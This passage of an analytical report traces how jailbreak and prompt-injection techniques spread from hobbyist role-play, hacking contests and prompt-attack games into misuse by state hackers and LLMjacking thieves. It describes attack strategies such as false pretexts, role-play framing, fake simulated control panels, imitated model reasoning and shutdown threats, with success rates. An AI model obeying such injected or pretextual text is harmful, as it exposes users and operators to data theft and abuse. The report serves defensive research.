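There is good evidence that the hackers took the 2024 jailbreaks from public sources, because they were online before the hackers used them and Google could match the text. But they did not work when the hackers tried them. The hacking-contest pretext worked at least to the extent that Gemini gave the attackers useful information, but the evidence that it originated in a low-stakes setting is weak.

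Google's account suggests that the attackers may have found the trick themselves, since it says they "appeared to learn" from the exchange in which Gemini first refused. But Google cannot see what users have read, and someone who had read about the trick on a forum could have behaved the same way, perhaps after first checking whether the direct question would work.

The general idea of a false excuse was public by then. The hobbyists' jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues studied in 2023, more than two years before Google's November report, already included posing as a scientist. This doesn't show that the attackers learnt from hobbyists. State-linked hackers have a much more obvious source for the idea in their own work, which already involves lying to strangers about who they are. The Iranian group APT42 writes to its victims in the name of well-known think tanks, and a North Korean group,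 UNC2970, poses as corporate recruiters.

State-linked hackers would very probably have found the hacking-contest pretext even without public jailbreaks. Within about a year, groups linked to China and Iran posed to AI models as contest players, students, researchers and employees of security firms. If hacking contests had never existed, the attackers whom Gemini refused could have used any of the other stories.

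The contests did give the attackers a believable pretext, because many people ask chatbots for help with hacking puzzles. A company that wants to serve those people can't treat a claim to be one of them as proof of bad intent. A low-stakes activity therefore helped the attackers, but this isn't transfer, because the players were telling the truth and had no technique to pass on. A company that had monitored them would have seen thousands of honest questions and no sign of the coming attack, so there is no lead time to measure.

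### Refusing students and defenders

Google responded to the contest case by disabling the attackers' accounts and passing what it had learnt to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. According to Google, the laboratory then strengthened Gemini and its classifiers, the separate filters that look for misuse, so that they could refuse help with such attacks. Google published no test results from before and after the change, so it is unclear whether Gemini now recognises the attackers' wording, the general excuse of a hacking contest or the dangerous request itself.

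Blocking the wording of the pretext would spare honest users but is easy to evade. If Gemini refused everyone who mentioned a contest, an attacker could claim to be a student instead. Refusing the underlying request whatever the excuse would be the most robust choice, but it would also turn away people whose job is to find weaknesses before criminals do. Google says it is trying to balance usefulness and security, but does not say how many players or students Gemini now refuses.

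Google's reports on the last months of 2025 contain mixed evidence. A Chinese group called UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, but Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that broke Google's rules. However, APT31 was using its security-researcher pretext on Gemini in the same quarter that Google announced its fix for the hacking-contest pretext.

Security questions are a standard example of the dual-use problem, in which the same knowledge serves attack and defence. Anthropic uses this to explain why it still releases capable models after hackers used one in an espionage campaign. It argues that the abilities the hackers exploited are also crucial for defenders, and says its own investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the case. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument does not depend on its motives. The dispute over Claude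 Fable 5 centred on the same difficulty, since repairing a security hole requires understanding it.

Attackers have also learnt to exploit refusals, so a model that refuses too readily can leave defenders less protected. CTech reported that a criminal group known as UNC6780 had put schematics for biological and nuclear weapons in its malware's comments, which are notes that the computer ignores when it runs the program. The group wanted the material to make AI security scanners refuse to inspect the code.

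flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt*, a critical blog post about Google's May 2026 report, objects to calling such requests jailbreaks at all. On this view Google is judging an ordinary professional question by the supposed allegiance of the person who asks it, as Cold War officials did when they called the same act intelligence collection or espionage depending on who performed it. The criticism is fair as far as a single question goes. An auditor who wants to examine a router's software may use the same words as a spy. It is less persuasive about the contest case, because those attackers had told Gemini about a system that had already been broken into.

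Checking identities would be of limited help, because an attacker's harmless explanation may be true. Two of the operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group described by Anthropic in September 2026 were undergraduates studying computing. A criminal in another Anthropic case claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Google has seen state-linked hackers use deliberately vulnerable practice systems to refine their attacks, so some of them could truthfully tell a chatbot that they were practising.

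An alarm that goes off whenever someone mentions a contest would be nearly useless. Suppose that 10,000 people tell a chatbot they are playing in one, and ten of them are lying. Only 0.1% of the alarm's warnings would be correct. Looking at a user's behaviour over time is more promising. The hackers Anthropic reported gave Claude tasks that seemed harmless individually, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. This approach spares honest users from refusals, but it lets an attacker get some work done first, which in that campaign was enough for a handful of successful break-ins.

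A company knows whether it has entered its own server in a hacking contest, information the model lacks. Clark therefore recommends that companies block traffic to their live systems when it carries a contest label or the catalogue number of a known flaw. This should produce few false alarms, since ordinary visitors have no reason to send either. He expects the labels to change as AI companies tighten their models, and attackers who read his article can remove them.

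## Stolen cloud accounts used to run sexual role-play

The state-linked hackers had to deceive Gemini or Claude to get help. By 2024, other criminals were stealing access to models from the companies that paid for it. The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking in May 2024. Researchers who managed to read the thieves' prompts mostly found sexual role-play.

Criminals were already stealing keys to cloud accounts before role-players gave them a new reason to do it. According to *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by Permiso, another security company, thieves who found a key to somebody's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account had for years used it to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. Permiso first saw a thief use a client's key for AI models on 20 February 2024. Within months, thieves with a new key were going straight to Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out models such as Anthropic's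 Claude.

### Customers for stolen models

SillyTavern, which seems to be the most popular program for this kind of role-play, provides a chat window but no model. Users must supply a key, a secret code that a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI uses to identify which account to bill. Long conversations are expensive, and many providers try to stop their models from writing adult content. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes a market that arose to sell these users access. Some of that access came from free trials or ordinary purchases, and some was stolen.

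Sellers usually hide the keys from customers by running a proxy, a server that receives a customer's message, adds a key and forwards the message to the model. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) reports finding more than 20 such proxies. People in communities devoted to adult content and AI characters shared access to proxies on 4chan and Discord. Access to one proxy cost $30 for 30 days.

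Some operators built chat services on stolen cloud accounts. Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs on Security (2024) that these operators charge subscribers but hijack other people's accounts to avoid paying for the subscribers' prompts.

Besides role-players, Sysdig mentions customers whom AI companies had banned and customers in countries under sanctions. It traced one user to a Russian university, where the stolen account was used for a student project about a chatbot for looking up timetables and grades. Thieves would have had some buyers without role-play, though probably far fewer.

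### A key leaked on purpose

Several of Permiso's clients had leaked their AWS keys, almost always by leaving them in public code on GitHub. None of them had turned on prompt logging, which AWS leaves off by default, so they could find out that a stranger had used a model on their account but not what the stranger had used it for.

To see what the thieves were doing, Permiso set up an AWS account with prompt logging and put its key on GitHub on 25 June 2024. People tried to use the key within minutes. According to Permiso's timeline, people on 12 networks tried it over the next six weeks, and the large volume of role-play began only on 5 August. Krebs on Security reported instead that a sex-chat service was using the key within minutes.

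Over two days the account then handled more than 75,000 successful requests, almost all of them sexual and almost all from a single internet address in Moldova. Ahl told Krebs on Security that much of the role-play was harmless. A small share, however, involved the sexual abuse of children. The AWS bill came to $3,500, or less than five cents a request.

The service added jailbreaks to its customers' conversations. Ahl said a typical jailbreak presented the user as a writer researching a book in which everyone was a consenting adult. When Permiso searched for the techniques, it found communities sharing jailbreak templates and advice on building role-play bots. Anthropic said it already knew of these jailbreaks and was working to block them.

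This is good evidence that role-play jailbreaks moved from hobbyist communities into a criminal business, where they clearly worked. The jailbreaks didn't cause the financial loss, since a thief who used the same key for harmless requests would have run up a similar bill. But they made the stolen access worth selling to people who wanted sexual content.

Permiso never established who ran the service. It suspected a link to Chub AI, a website where people create and share role-play characters, because almost every character name it looked up from the captured prompts also appeared there. Chub replied that it ran its own models on its own machines, and that anyone using stolen keys could choose from many other chat programs. The names are weak evidence, as Permiso acknowledges, since anyone could have copied the characters from the site. Chub's founder had told Fortune that it was bringing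 in more than $1 million a year, which does show that people would pay for this kind of product.

AWS objected that Permiso had ignored basic security advice, and said that Permiso had put no customers at risk. AWS had noticed the exposed key on the first day and warned Permiso, which deliberately left it working. The objection is reasonable with regard to the six weeks, because a customer who acted on the first warning would have lost little. But thieves had already used the accounts of several real clients, so the objection does not answer the wider concern. The automatic restrictions that AWS placed on the key on 1 August also did not cover Bedrock. AWS stopped the role-play service about 35 hours after the flood began, and it added Bedrock to those restrictions shortly before Krebs on Security published its story in October.

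### What Sysdig found in stolen accounts

Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock by people using stolen credentials in 2024. About 95% of the prompts it captured were role-play, mostly adult. The rest included the Russian student's project, requests to read text out of images and an attempt to cheat at a puzzle. One user had a model write a program that would repeatedly send Claude the same request, discard refusals and save the other answers.

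The 95% is a share of prompts. The share of people was probably lower, because a role-player may send hundreds of short messages in an evening, while someone who wants malware may need only a few. Sysdig also saw 61,000 of the requests within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July, so a few busy services could account for most of the sample.

Careful thieves avoid accounts that record prompts, so neither Permiso nor Sysdig could study a typical thief, and both learnt most about people who hadn't checked for logging. The proxy program that Permiso found most often in its clients' cases checks for prompt logging and, by default, won't use a key if logging is on. Sysdig saw other attackers turn the logging off. A hacker has at least as much reason to check as the operator of a sex-chat service, so hacking may have been more common than these samples suggest.

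Ahl concludes from this that prompt logging deters some thieves as well as recording what they do. Logging would not have deterred the service in Moldova.

Sysdig's best-known estimates of the cost to victims are for a worst case. It calculated that a thief using Claude 2 could cost an account's owner $46,000 a day, and that one using Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model, could cost them more than $100,000. Permiso's actual bill averaged less than $2,000 a day during the flood.

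The proxy that charged $30 a month falls in between. In four and a half days, its users used about 2.2 billion tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The proxy's counter showed a cost of $21,868, but it priced every token as input (text sent to the model), which is cheaper than output (text the model writes). Sysdig averaged the two prices and estimated almost $50,000, which is probably too high because it assumes that models wrote half of the text. The average request used nearly 17,000 tokens, far more than most replies, so most of the tokens were probably input. The proxy held 36 keys when Sysdig looked, so the cost was likely split among several victims.

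### Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The customers were paying for OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E, through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In December Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered essential to the operation.

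In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the people in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. Microsoft's chart shows Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers.

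Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several Microsoft customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and used them to generate thousands of harmful images. Some were intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. It also alleges that the group's software helped users find ways around the safety filters. The legal claims include computer fraud and racketeering.

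Microsoft's allegations vary by defendant. It alleges that three of the unidentified users accessed its systems unlawfully but says they did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complications if prosecutors opened a criminal case, but kept the right to bring them again. Microsoft announced publicly that the group used credentials collected from public sources, but it admits in the complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the defendants got all the stolen keys.

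The case concerns images rather than conversations with characters, but its tools connect it to the role-play trade. Permiso and Sysdig both name the same freely available proxy program as the most popular, and Sysdig describes role-players using it to reach models through SillyTavern. Microsoft links the person in Illinois to the program's online code repository, at the address Permiso gives, and alleges that Yuen, Krysiak and Tấn each had a version of the program.

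A shared program does not prove that the same people were involved, because anyone could download it. It is also unclear whether role-players used it first. Permiso saw stolen keys being used for AI models five months before Microsoft did, but those dates only show when each company noticed. If the allegations are true, software that gave role-players cheap access to a chat model also helped people make sexual images of real people, which is a more serious harm than running up someone's cloud bill.

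After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels speculated about who the defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft sees this reaction as a sign that the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. The lawsuit may have frightened those people, but Sysdig was still finding proxies that February, including the one that sold access for $30.

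Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Its list of past operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, runs to June 2026 and reports no judgment or arrest in this case, although it reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other operations. Law360's page on the suit, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists no coverage after January 2025. The allegations therefore appear to remain unproven.

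### Hijacked models and hacking in 2026

By 2026 the trade no longer depended on role-play communities. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an online marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Cohen and Fogel, who work for Pillar Security, set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They found that the marketplace's operators tested AI servers left open to the internet, usually within hours of a public scan finding them.

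Like the role-play proxies, the marketplace sold other people's computing power cheaply and advertised on Discord, though it also used Telegram. But Cohen and Fogel do not report what its customers wanted the models for, and they trace it to an operator whose aliases do not match any in Microsoft's case. The shared use of Discord is only weak evidence of a connection.

Cohen and Fogel also saw a separate group searching for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. By late January, this group produced 60% of the attack traffic. Cohen and Fogel think it was preparing to break further into the companies' networks, but they found no link between the group and the marketplace. In *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), a Sysdig strategist warns that people who buy stolen access may have other plans for the victim's systems. That is plausible, but Morin gives no example of a buyer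 who had such plans.

In June 2026, Sysdig observed someone using a hijacked model for hacking. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker found a model server open to the internet without a password and connected it to an automated hacking tool. The tool looked for weaknesses in a target, wrote code to exploit them and tried to break in, using the model to decide what to do at every step. Sysdig could observe the server, so it captured the instructions the tool sent. They repeatedly described the work as an authorised security test, the same pretext that state-linked hackers had used on Claude and Gemini.

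The person kept improving the tool during a session of about eight and a half hours and returned two days later with the improved version. All the targets were private systems used for practice, including addresses that the hacking-training company HackTheBox uses for its labs. Clark admits that the person's intention is unclear and that the tool could have a legitimate use, although taking the computing power was illegal.

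Both this person and the role-play trade used computing power that somebody else paid for, but nothing in Clark's account connects them. The person was not chatting with the model or reselling access, and using an open server requires no stolen key, proxy or seller. The closest low-stakes activity is hacking practice, but the person was testing a new tool, not applying a trick from a game.

The other Sysdig cases from 2026 are no closer to role-play. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) mentions an intruder who took control of a company's cloud account in eight minutes, copied data and then used the account for LLMjacking. Morin also describes JADEPUFFER, an extortion attack that an AI agent carried out after a human chose the target. The agent searched for keys to AI services before it encrypted the victim's data. Morin suggests that such an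 attack could itself run on stolen computing power, but presents no evidence that this one did.

Morin also overstates what is known about the hijacked server in Clark's case by saying that its model had its safety guardrails removed. According to Clark, the tool requested at least seven models by name, and only one of them, which it requested in its first attempts, had its guardrails removed.

However, a link between role-players and hackers would be hard to detect. When a hacker buys access through a proxy, the AI company sees requests from the victim's account, and a victim who doesn't log prompts sees only a larger bill.

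Permiso's leaked key is the best evidence that role-players and more dangerous people could end up with the same access. People on 12 networks tried the key, and Permiso identified a role-play service behind only one large burst of use. It does not report what the others wanted. The role-play was by far the most conspicuous use, but it started about six weeks after the first attempts, so a company that relied on a surge of role-play to detect the theft would have left the key available to everyone else during that time.

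## Prompt-attack games and prize competitions that record every attempt

Permiso and Sysdig could read only the prompts of thieves who hadn't checked whether anyone was recording them. Players of prompt-attack games know that the organisers keep everything they type. The organisers also know when each attack took place and whether it worked, and they can retry it on other models, so these games provide the best measurements of transfer. However, researchers carried the attacks from one setting to another, so the measurements show how well a technique would work elsewhere, not how often criminals pick it up.

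### A bank guarded by prompts

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which every player has an account at an imaginary bank. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, guards the accounts. Each player chooses a secret access code and writes instructions for the model, which should say "access granted" to anyone who enters the code and to nobody else. Other players try to get in without seeing the code or the instructions.

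Suppose Ann chooses the code "marmalade" and tells the model to accept nothing else. Ben attacks her account by typing a message, which the game places between the opening and closing parts of Ann's instructions and sends to the model. He might ask for a poem about the password to get the model to reveal it, and then enter the code himself. Toyer and colleagues call this prompt extraction. He might instead try to make the model say "access granted" without the code, by claiming that the rules have changed. They call this prompt hijacking. If Ben succeeds, he takes a fraction of Ann's money, and if he fails, Ann earns a little. Ann can't protect herself by telling the model to refuse everyone, because the game won't save a code that the model doesn't accept.

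Players made 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct, and wrote 46,457 defences. The researchers sorted successful attacks by strategy and tracked each strategy's popularity over nine weeks. At first most players just asked or ordered the model to let them in. Many then switched to a role-play in which the model became a talking door. Later they began adding a rare fragment of text that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat correctly and that often made it ignore the defender's instructions.

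The game helped these strategies spread because players studied the attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and reused the best parts. Some ideas came from outside the game. Someone had already published the odd fragment in a list of similar glitches, and a Twitter user had shown that a long run of one repeated character made GPT-3.5 Turbo produce random text. As far as Toyer and colleagues know, the players were the first to turn this harmless curiosity into a prompt injection attack, and their victims lost only play money.

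### Trying the game's attacks on real products

Toyer and colleagues then tried the players' strategies on products already in use, starting with a mild request. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard all refused to joke about Kim Jong Un when asked directly, so the researchers adapted attacks from the game to request a joke. They picked three attacks that had shown promise with one wording of the request and tested each on all three chatbots with ten different wordings. One attack reliably produced jokes from all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than a piece of irrelevant text.

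The researchers chose these three attacks for their promise, so one in three would be a generous estimate of the success rate for the game's attacks as a whole. On the other hand, the players had written them as prompt injections to override another player's instructions, yet the successful one also worked as a jailbreak on three companies' models.

More dangerous requests took more work. Bing Chat and Notion AI, a writing tool, both refused to explain how to make a bomb. The researchers got instructions from each by combining an opening from the game with a jailbreak they wrote themselves, partly using tricks learnt from the players. The attacks therefore still needed people who knew a lot about jailbreaks.

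Toyer and colleagues also looked for products on which to test prompt injection itself. They could usually override the developers' instructions with little effort, without the players' more sophisticated strategies. This supports the rival claim that attackers would manage without the games, at least in 2023. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, but they named the products because they didn't think this would help attackers much when anyone could already find fresher jailbreaks on sites such as Jailbreak Chat.

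### From one password to ten agents

In Gandalf, a simpler online game that the security company Lakera launched in May 2023, the player tries to get a model to reveal a password. Each level has a stronger defence. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million players had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses. Nobody has to judge whether an attack worked, because the player confirms it by entering the right password.

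In October and early November 2024 the researchers ran a version of the game that randomly assigned each player a model and a task, and randomised the order of the middle levels. The 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The researchers then replayed the last prompt from each session against three kinds of defence. Only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three, so each defence caught some that another missed. The final level combined the three defences, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it beat it, depending on the task.

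The researchers also found that if the combined defence had ended a session after flagging three prompts, it would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every defence. Companies watching for misuse could therefore use an attacker's earlier failures to detect an attack that looks harmless on its own. But the same limit would shut out some innocent users whose requests look suspicious.

Pfister and colleagues warn that extracting a password is a narrow task. Much of the harm people fear from agents doesn't involve secrets in a model's instructions, and a careful company wouldn't put any there. Wells Fargo's assistant, for example, never passes account numbers to its model.

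Lakera's next game, Gandalf Agent Breaker, asked players to attack ten simulated applications, with goals that included stealing data and misusing an agent's tools. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, used a trial of this game to build a test called b3. The 947 players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, which the game scored from 0 to 100. A score above 75 counted as success, and 10,935 attacks (5.6%) succeeded.

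To find the strongest attacks, the researchers reran every successful attack on each of the seven models that players had faced and averaged the scores. Each application had three levels of defence, and they kept the seven best attacks for each level. This gave 210 attacks, about 0.1% of everything they had collected. They then tested 34 models by trying each application's 21 attacks against all three of its levels, five times each. A model's vulnerability score is the average over its 3,150 trials, from 0 (complete resistance) to 1 (complete failure).

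Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most secure. Models were usually more secure when they could reason before answering, but their size made no meaningful difference. More capable models tended to be more secure, though the two most capable ranked only eighth and fourteenth. Models that companies keep on their own servers were generally more secure than those anyone can download, but the comparison is not quite fair because companies often add filters that the downloaded models lack.

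None of the players had attacked Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, because the only Claude models among the game's seven were older versions. The ranking therefore shows how well attacks on earlier models carried over to newer ones. It hardly changed when Bazinska and colleagues selected the attacks differently. But every selection came from the same game, and someone attacking Haiku 4.5 directly could have found weaknesses that none of those attacks exploited.

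### Prizes for hijacking agents

Gray Swan, another security company, pays people to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest the company held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario they had to get a medical clerk's assistant to disclose another patient's records, and in another they had to make a drug company's agent sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price. The tools and records were simulated, unlike in Freysa, a game in which players tried to talk an agent out of a real prize fund.

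Contestants got every model to break its rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. Contestants could try several messages in a session, so these rates are higher than the share of individual attempts that succeeded, about 3.4%.

Gray Swan devoted a later contest entirely to indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give the user no sign in its final reply that anything was wrong. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker wins if the assistant marks a message about an important contract deadline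 as read and leaves it out of the summary.

Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four trial scenarios, contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Capability was a poor predictor of security across companies, but Anthropic's more capable models were also more secure.

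Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models came first, which raises the question of whether the comparison was fair. The organisers sensibly hid each model's identity from contestants, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. However, the organisers turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini. Since reasoning usually helped in the b3 tests, this difference is unlikely to explain why Gemini did worst.

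### Attacks that worked on other models and tasks

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks that beat Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. The attacks that beat Qwen never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern. It also reports that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, which fits the earlier evidence that jailbreaks transfer best between models with a common base.

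A company that watches games should therefore pay close attention to which model the players are fooling. Tricks that defeat a weak model in a game are little threat to a bank that uses a strong one, but a trick that defeats the strongest model available should concern nearly everyone who uses a model. The figures for Opus rest on only 44 attacks, and contestants who had beaten one model could adapt their attacks for another, which may make transfer look easier than it is. But the gap between strong-to-weak and weak-to-strong transfer is so wide that neither problem is likely to explain it.

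Some attacks also worked across tasks with hardly any changes. The most general one in the later contest told the agent it was in a simulated environment and presented a fake control panel. Versions of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is close to game framing, which means telling a model it is in a game so that harmful acts appear to be permitted moves. In the spring 2025 contest, one template, in which only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

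Most successful attacks in the spring contest, however, were tailored to a particular model and scenario. Bazinska and colleagues likewise found that the Agent Breaker attacks were much less effective when used on a different application.

Some contestants also used an idea familiar from the role-play forums: they promised the agent rewards or threatened to shut it down, much as users had threatened ChatGPT with the DAN 5.0 prompt in February 2023. These attempts succeeded 4.0% of the time, slightly more often than average. The idea therefore still worked more than two years later, and against agents as well as chatbots. Nothing shows that the contestants got it from DAN, though, and it is simple enough for several people to have thought of it.

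The most successful strategy, at 4.3%, was to insert text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Contestants had also used it in spring 2025. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models recognise who is speaking mainly by the style of the text. Contestants seem to have exploited this weakness before researchers explained it.

### What a success rate of 0.5% means

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. Contestants could read the whole conversation between the user and the agent before writing their attack. They also knew exactly which action the agent had to take, including details such as an email's identification number. A real attacker would have to discover or guess these things. The organisers also asked AI companies to turn off the extra filters some of them put around their models.

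This bound applies to a single attack of the type the contest allowed. Contestants couldn't build up to a harmful request over several exchanges, so the contest didn't measure how often that would work. The rate also includes all the beginners' failed experiments, so somebody who already has a good attack can expect to do better, as the reruns on the weaker models show.

An attacker can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a separate Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that Opus resisted some kinds of attack quite consistently, although 100 attempts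 were usually enough to succeed.

The prizes affected what people tried. Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 people in spring 2025, and gave the ten best contestants a fast track to job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. It rewarded people for finding many successful attacks, which makes it worthwhile to reuse an attack wherever it works. It also rewarded being the first to break a model in a particular scenario, which makes it worthwhile to hurry. Tensor Trust involved no real money, but its leading players also kept reusing attacks, robbing weak accounts until the organisers made them obey restrictions, such as using no vowels, when they attacked someone of lower rank.

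A few skilled people also had a large influence on the later contest. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of attacks that worked across several scenarios. One person wrote every attack in the largest group, which used a simulated environment, and three of the other groups also had one author each. If those four people had not taken part, the researchers might have missed most of what they learnt about general attacks. A contestant who sends hundreds of variations on one idea can also raise or lower the success rate recorded for that strategy.

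For these reasons, the researchers warn against treating the rates as measures of how secure a model is in real use. The models' ranking is more reliable than the percentages because it changed little during the contest and held up fairly well in the reruns.

### Who receives the attacks

The organisers of these games have become more careful about what they publish. Toyer and colleagues released almost all the attacks from Tensor Trust. Pfister and colleagues published their 279,675 prompts from Gandalf under a licence that forbids attacking systems without the owners' consent, though this would not deter a criminal. Bazinska and colleagues held back the strongest attacks. Those they released have an average score of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the 210 they used in their test.

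Gray Swan released even less from its indirect-injection contest. It published the scenarios, the judging software, and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed-weight model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that AI companies receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, receive everything.

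CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency will use the data to improve its own security tests and advise on future contests. CAISI values contests because contestants change their methods when something stops working, while fixed tests go out of date as companies learn to resist the published attacks.

According to the transfer results, the attacks that beat Opus are the most likely to beat other companies' models, but under these rules Anthropic is the only AI company that receives them. Its competitors would see these attacks only if contestants had also tried them on the competitors' models. The restriction is understandable, since Anthropic would hardly want competitors to have a collection of attacks on its best model. The two government institutes have the whole collection and could warn a company that its model is vulnerable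 without saying whose model the attack first beat.

Game studios and banks that rent models get even less. They can test their products on the published attacks, which are weak by design, or ask Gray Swan to run the full test. Gray Swan also sells security testing and monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are easy to attack. Government institutes and several AI companies were also involved, which makes it less likely that this interest distorted the results.

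### Later contests and automated attackers

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the indirect-injection contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. On 20 October 2026, according to its *Latest News*, Gray Swan announced a redesigned contest platform and a $300,000 challenge, its largest prize pool so far. The company wants to attract people from all backgrounds, which might reduce its dependence on a few experts.

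By then, the attacks that people had found in earlier contests were becoming less effective against the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contest worked against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But they showed that an automated attacker could still use prompt injection to break models, including some of Google's own.

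AI companies receive the attacks on their models partly so that they can train against them. A model that scores below 1% on old attacks may therefore have learnt to resist those attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones. The hobbyists' prompts of 2023 followed the same pattern.

Companies now generate many attacks themselves. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna, another GPT-5.6 model. An automated attacker can run continuously without prize money. But Kurakin and colleagues point out that outsiders can't repeat most such tests, because developers keep their automated attackers private for fear of misuse. A public contest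 at least lets people outside the company take part.

### Do contests make it unnecessary to watch ordinary games?

A company studying attacks on agents would learn much more from a contest than from the players of an ordinary game. It would know what the attacker was trying to do and whether the attempt worked, without having to read the conversations of people playing for fun. Contests are also cheap. Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes for the contest that produced 8,648 successful injections, or less than $5 for each, excluding the cost of staff and of running the models.

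Ordinary players also rarely practise indirect injection, because they type directly to the character. In spring 2025, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. A company that watched only its players' chats could therefore miss the attacks that most threaten its agents.

Contests can partly replace forum monitoring, because contestants use what they have read elsewhere. Tensor Trust players took two of their most useful tricks from posts by people who had merely noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved oddly.

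Contestants pursue goals that the organisers choose, and they can find only what the scenarios allow. In Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest the agent got a single turn, so nobody could try to influence it gradually over weeks. People who use companion apps have conversations that last for months, often without intending any attack, and they may stumble on ways to influence a model that no organiser thought to include. A contest about passwords or purchases also can't show how a chatbot might influence a lonely user.

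One possible compromise is to follow the example of Gandalf, whose players know that the point is to attack the model. More than a million people have played it, far more than have entered Gray Swan's contests. A game studio could add a similar mode to an ordinary game, where players who wanted to break a character could do so openly and let the studio keep the results. The studio would still need to look elsewhere for problems that arise when nobody is trying to break anything.

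## Game rules used to trick agents that hold money or passwords

Most prompt-attack games put only play money or simulated records at risk. In Freysa, a public game that ended in late November 2024, an AI agent controlled a fund of real cryptocurrency, and players paid for each attempt to persuade the agent to hand it over.

### Freysa's prize fund

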